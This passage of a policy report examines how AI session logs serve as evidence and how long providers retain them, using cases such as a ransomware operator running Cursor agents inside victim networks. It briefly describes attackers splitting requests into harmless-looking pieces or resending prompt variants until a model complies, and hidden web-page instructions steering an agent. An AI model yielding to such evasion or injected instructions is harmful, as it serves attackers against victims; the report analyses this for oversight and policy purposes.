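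The chain of custody is the history of who held the evidence, when they had it and what they did with it. It is separate from the hash chain in a log. Hashing a disk when it is seized makes this history easier to defend, since anyone can later check that the copy has not changed. Gaps in custody often reduce the weight of evidence without excluding it. In the OALABS case, a court could check that the intruder's files had not changed if someone hashed them when the server's owner copied them. Otherwise it would have to rely more on testimony about what happened to the files after they were copied.

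An authenticated record can still be challenged as hearsay. The hearsay rule restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. A defendant's own prompts usually fall outside the rule when the prosecution offers them, provided there is enough evidence that the defendant wrote them. US courts also generally do not apply the rule to output that a machine generates on its own, because the rule concerns statements by people. An agent's claim that it uploaded a database could therefore reach a jury even though nobody can cross-examine the agent.

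Proposed Rule 707 would have required AI output that amounts to an expert's opinion to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony when a party offered it without an expert witness. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives one of the drafting committee's examples, an AI report that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. Such a rule would mostly not cover a transcript of commands and results, but it could cover a model's conclusion that two sets of prompts came from the same person.

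Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed. The comment period ended in February 2026, and in May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned to gather more views, including at a small conference in the autumn, and that the American Bar Association considered the rule redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

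The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the existing rules can handle most AI evidence, including forgeries. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his argument that the rules leave a gap when non-expert witnesses repeat an AI system's conclusions. No rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The same gap could matter if a detective had a model read thousands of transcripts in a case and then told the jury whom it had identified.

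## Retention rules and the cost to privacy

Sealing a record does not help investigators if the provider deletes it before they request it. AI companies delete most of their logs on a schedule that depends on the customer's contract, the model and whether an automated system flagged the session. Keeping logs longer would help investigators who discover an attack late, but most of the extra records would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

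### What the providers keep

The retention periods below come mainly from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Data usage*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and API documentation, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and cloud documentation, and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

| Provider | Consumers | Businesses | Zero-retention customers | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
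| Anthropic | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; Claude Code sessions 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training | Up to 30 days as standard | No content after the reply; 30 days for the most capable models | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| OpenAI | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Abuse-monitoring logs up to 30 days | No content in those logs | No fixed limit |
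| Google | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off saving | Up to 30 days for designated advanced models | Depends on contract and settings | Up to 90 days for other cloud models |
| Cursor | No period given | No period given | No content at model providers in Privacy Mode | The model provider's own period |

Anthropic's business terms are less clear than the table suggests. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* promises API customers deletion within 30 days, while its *API and data retention* describes prompts and outputs as not retained by default, except with the most capable models. Both can be true if 30 days is an upper limit, so an investigator may have less than a month to obtain the records.

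The longest-lived copy of an employee's session may be one that the employer can retrieve. Anthropic's Compliance API gives organisations records of their members' activity. Where these include transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on users' machines, Anthropic stores the transcripts for six years by default, though the organisation can set a different period. Anthropic may therefore still hold a transcript long after Claude Code has deleted it from the employee's laptop.

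Some of the other long retention periods are less useful for attribution. Anthropic de-identifies the chats it keeps for up to five years for training. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, but disconnects them from the user's account. A search by account might miss both, although a name or address in the text could still identify the writer.

Google's consumer figures also apply to its Gemini chat apps, which are separate from its coding agents. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, consumers lost access to Gemini CLI on 18 June 2026 and can move to Antigravity, a newer family of products.

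Zero retention has several exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged content for up to two years. Anthropic also warns that a developer who logs in to Claude Code with a personal account falls outside the employer's arrangement. Since 9 June 2026, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, most organisations have also had to accept 30 days of retention to use its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable.

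OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. However, it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so a customer under suspicion would have time to stop or switch providers.

Who holds the record can depend on where the customer bought access. When a customer uses one of Anthropic's Mythos-class models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, Anthropic leaves the retained data in the cloud company's environment. Google requires customers to let it share prompts and responses from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. For most of its own models, Google logs only prompts that its classifiers flag, and by default it doesn't log even those for customers with a negotiated master agreement. Customers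 must take specific steps to reach zero retention, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

### What a 30-day window loses

The Aurora ransomware case, in which an operator ran Cursor inside victims' networks, shows how quickly a provider's records can disappear. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* dates the recovered sessions from 8 April to 21 May 2026. Gambit published its findings on 27 August, 98 days after the last recovered session and the same day as Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026).

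A provider that deleted each unflagged record after 30 days would have started deleting records of the 44-day campaign on 8 May, while the attacks were still going on. By 21 May it would have lost the records from the first 13 days, and on 20 June it would have deleted the last of the unflagged records.

| Retention period | Oldest record left on 27 August | Part of the campaign still on record |
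|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28 July | None |
| 90 days | 29 May | None |
| 120 days | 29 April | The last 23 of 44 days |
| 180 days | 28 February | All of it |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* gives 26 May as the end of the activity. That shortens the gap to 93 days, still longer than a 90-day window.

These figures may overstate the loss, because publication comes later than discovery. Gambit needed time to analyse the files and may have contacted the companies long before August. If it had asked for a hold on 10 June, for example, a provider with a 30-day window could have saved everything from 11 May on, which would cover the last 11 days of the campaign. The actual loss depends on when each provider learned which records to keep, and the published accounts don't give that date.

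The example is also generous in assuming that a provider kept the content at all. The operator was using Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Cursor. If Privacy Mode was on, Cursor's agreements would have prevented Anthropic from storing the prompts unless they triggered an abuse detector. If it was off, Cursor may have stored them for a period it does not state. If the prompts had been flagged, Anthropic could have kept them until spring 2028 under its two-year limit for flagged content.

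Other cases come to light much faster. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes 105 attack projects that an operator launched between 10 and 15 September 2026. Gambit published the report on 22 September, when a 30-day retention window would still have covered all of them. But the campaign had begun in July, so records of its first weeks would have been deleted.

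### Duties to keep records and duties to delete them

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and deployers (the organisations that use them) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would have been enough for Aurora. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

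Even then, the duty will not apply to most coding agents. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, and the list of high-risk purposes includes hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure but not general programming. An agent that a company deploys to help run a power grid could qualify, but Claude Code does not become high-risk when an intruder uses it against a power company. Separate rules require the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but these rules set no retention period for ordinary sessions.

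The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed time limit, so a provider that wanted to keep every prompt for six months to catch a few attackers would have to show why a shorter period or less data would not be enough. It could more easily justify keeping prompts from a flagged account than from all its customers.

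In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep all customers' traffic and location data for between six months and two years. The directive did not cover the content of calls, but the court still objected that it covered people with no link to serious crime. The ruling would count against a law that forced AI companies to keep everyone's records, even if the law covered only metadata, but it doesn't decide what they may keep voluntarily.

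US federal law sets no general retention period for AI prompts. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, investigators can require a covered provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once for another 90, while they seek a warrant or court order. How well the Act's categories fit AI services is not fully settled. A preservation request can't bring back deleted records. A request sent on the day of the Aurora report would have come more than two months too late to preserve an unflagged session with 30-day retention.

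In October 2025, Forbes reported that investigators had used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify the user behind particular prompts, and called it the first known US warrant of its kind. The suspect in a child abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT use and shared some of his prompts. Investigators identified him by other means. Unlike a request for a named person's account, such a request may require the provider to search many people's conversations to find the one that matches.

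A civil court can also change what a provider keeps. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted and API content not subject to a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI told users that the order did not change how it used their chats for training.

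OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties agreed to lift it. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order, as well as new data from some accounts the publishers identified. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations as evidence, without requiring that any of the users be suspected of wrongdoing. A district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

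By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which was law. The main terms that Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) concern a federal regulator, evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, not how long a provider keeps a customer's sessions. One of the three, the draft SAFE AI Act, might affect retention indirectly by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer facing such a claim would want the log showing what the user had asked for.

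### What ordinary users stand to lose

A transcript includes whatever the agent read, so it can expose far more than the user typed. Anthropic asks some Claude Code users for permission to look at their session to improve the product. If they agree, the software removes text that matches known patterns of keys and tokens before uploading the transcript, but leaves source code and file contents as they are. Such a filter can catch an access key with a standard prefix but may miss a database password that looks like an ordinary word. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months.

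Users also bring personal matters to a coding agent. The intruder in the OALABS case asked Claude to edit his résumé, and many honest users presumably do the same. A user in legal trouble may confide even more. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents a defendant had prepared with Claude.

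Researchers looking for attackers have already read innocent people's records. They read the web developer's sessions in the OALABS case and the workspace of an apparently legitimate security researcher in the Talos collection.

Stored records can also be stolen. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats and secret keys. The longer a provider keeps records, the more a single breach can expose. A provider that handles ten million sessions a day would hold 300 million sessions if it kept each for 30 days, and 1.8 billion if it kept each for 180 days.

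Keeping only flagged content reduces this exposure, but it can still affect many more honest users than attackers. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, and a classifier flags 90 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest. It would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 others, so about 92 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to honest users. Providers don't publish the real figures. People who defend networks are especially likely to be flagged wrongly because they handle real attack code, as Hugging Face's staff did when commercial models blocked their requests.

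Anthropic limits who can see retained data from its most capable models. By default its staff can't read the conversations, and a small group of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled process, for example after a conversation is flagged. Anthropic says it records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter. These controls reduce the risk of casual snooping, but they can't stop a court from ordering disclosure or rule out a break-in.

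### Keep more, keep less, or leave it with the customer

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the most detailed case for keeping content. An attacker can split a break-in into requests that each look harmless, or send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt until the model complies. Anthropic argues that it can detect such patterns only by storing data and comparing it across sessions and accounts. It also wants to catch thieves who use a customer's stolen login.

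Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic admitting that its 30-day rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success". This makes Anthropic's argument for the rule more credible, because a company has little reason to annoy its customers for data it doesn't need and has promised not to train on. The argument supports keeping data long enough for automated detection, but it doesn't establish how long outside investigators need.

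*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers retain information such as activity logs and make it available to investigators on request. The paper divides the causes of an incident into those in the system itself, its surroundings and the agent's reasoning. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page belongs to the surroundings, while a misunderstood request belongs to the reasoning. Investigators need records because the damage alone often doesn't show which kind of cause was responsible. Retention could also protect users, because the log may show that an instruction to delete a database came from a web page and not from the user.

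In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) consider activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers that show which agent is acting. They recognise that all three could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold the information. They also discuss agents that run without a central provider, for which cloud companies or the makers of online tools might have to supply the records. An identifier might be a less intrusive substitute for a long content log, since a victim could note which agent had connected without anyone storing its owner's conversations, but an intruder would have a strong incentive to remove it.

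OpenAI argues for keeping as little data as possible, at least for business customers. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) points out that organisations handle financial records, health data and confidential research, and that a provider's retention rule can conflict with promises they have made to others. A provider can't leak or surrender content it never stored. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued during the New York Times dispute that conversations with an AI should be protected like those with a lawyer or doctor. For consumers, though, OpenAI keeps saved chats until the user deletes them. Moxie Marlinspike, a co-creator of the encrypted messenger Signal, has gone further with Confer, an AI assistant designed so that its operator can't read users' conversations.

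Both companies have since turned to a third arrangement, in which the customer controls the stored content. Under Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep activity data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins and send any warnings to the customer. The customer's staff then investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the content.

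OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, works similarly, but OpenAI also receives a limited signal with the type and severity of the suspected activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the underlying content, for example to appeal. Axios reports that the system is for eligible enterprise and API customers, not for people on consumer ChatGPT plans.

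Banks have good reasons to prefer this arrangement. If someone steals a bank employee's login, the bank can check the session against its own staff records to look for the thief. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, supports the arrangement in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A critic in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that keeping data from the company's staff doesn't keep it from the company's systems. The objection is fair, since both schemes are designed for automated analysis.

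Customer-held storage is much less useful when the customer is the attacker. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the records but doesn't stop the customer from deleting them. A warning sent to a criminal's front company would only alert the criminal. Depositing hashes with an outside party could expose the deletion but not restore the lost text. Customer-held storage therefore suits companies that might be victims of misuse, and both providers limit it to eligible business customers.

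### Compromises tested on known cases

Several compromises would keep less than full transcripts, or keep full transcripts for fewer people. The table assumes that providers delete ordinary content after 30 days but keep any hashes and metadata (the account, times, session identifiers and network addresses) for a year. It then adds one measure at a time.

| Added measure | Aurora, on 27 August | OALABS intruder | Mexican government intrusions |
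|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of each message, stored with the account | Could link recovered messages to an account | Could link recovered messages to the accounts that sent them | Could check the wording of recovered messages |
| Metadata | Account, times and network addresses | The same, including use of stolen accounts | The same, but not what ChatGPT replied |
| Hold on flagged sessions | Nothing without a flag | Perhaps ten of more than 1,000 sessions | The flagged sessions |
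| Hold on the whole flagged account | Nothing without a flag | Everything from up to 30 days before the first flag | Whatever remained when the provider acted |
| Court order for access | No content | Content from the last 30 days | Content from the last 30 days |

Hashes would have been useful in all three cases because investigators had recovered transcripts to compare them with. The provider would have had to hash each message separately, since a transcript may not reproduce a whole request exactly. Hashes would also have let OpenAI search for the prompts in the child-abuse case without reading anyone's stored chats. They would have helped little with VoidLink, whose developer left plans on the server but no conversation. Even if part of a plan matched a message, the hash would not show what else the developer had asked for.

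Metadata would help investigators more, because they can use it without a transcript. In the Aurora case, the times and network addresses might have led them to a person even after Anthropic or Cursor had deleted the prompts. In the OALABS case, the same data could have shown when a stolen account moved to the intruder's server, but it might not have distinguished the two users during the two weeks when both could have been working from the same machine.

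A year of metadata can reveal when people work, where they travel and sometimes who employs them, which is why excluding content did not save the EU's telecoms directive from being struck down. Attackers steal even basic account data. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API users from Mixpanel, its web analytics provider. Keeping network addresses for only six months would still have covered the Aurora gap and halved the amount at risk.

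For content, whether a provider keeps only flagged sessions or the whole account matters more than how long it keeps them. The OALABS intruder's request to edit a résumé broke no rule, so a provider that kept only his flagged sessions would probably have deleted the best clue to his identity. An account-wide hold could have kept it, but such holds also preserve the private work of anyone wrongly flagged and, when an account is stolen, the rightful owner's sessions. A short hold, followed by prompt human review and deletion if the flag proves wrong, would limit the harm to privacy.

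A court order cannot recover what the provider has already deleted, but requiring one can make the other measures safer, because someone independent must then decide whether anyone outside the company may read the content. For example, a provider could preserve an account's text when a classifier flags the account, and release that text to police only with a warrant.

Faster reporting would save more evidence without increasing routine retention. Researchers who find an exposed directory could send the session identifiers to the provider the same day, and the provider could preserve records from only the matching accounts. No preservation law lets a private security company demand this, so the provider would have to agree. Saving the records of the entire Aurora campaign this way would have required a report by 8 May, about two weeks before the operator's attacks ended.
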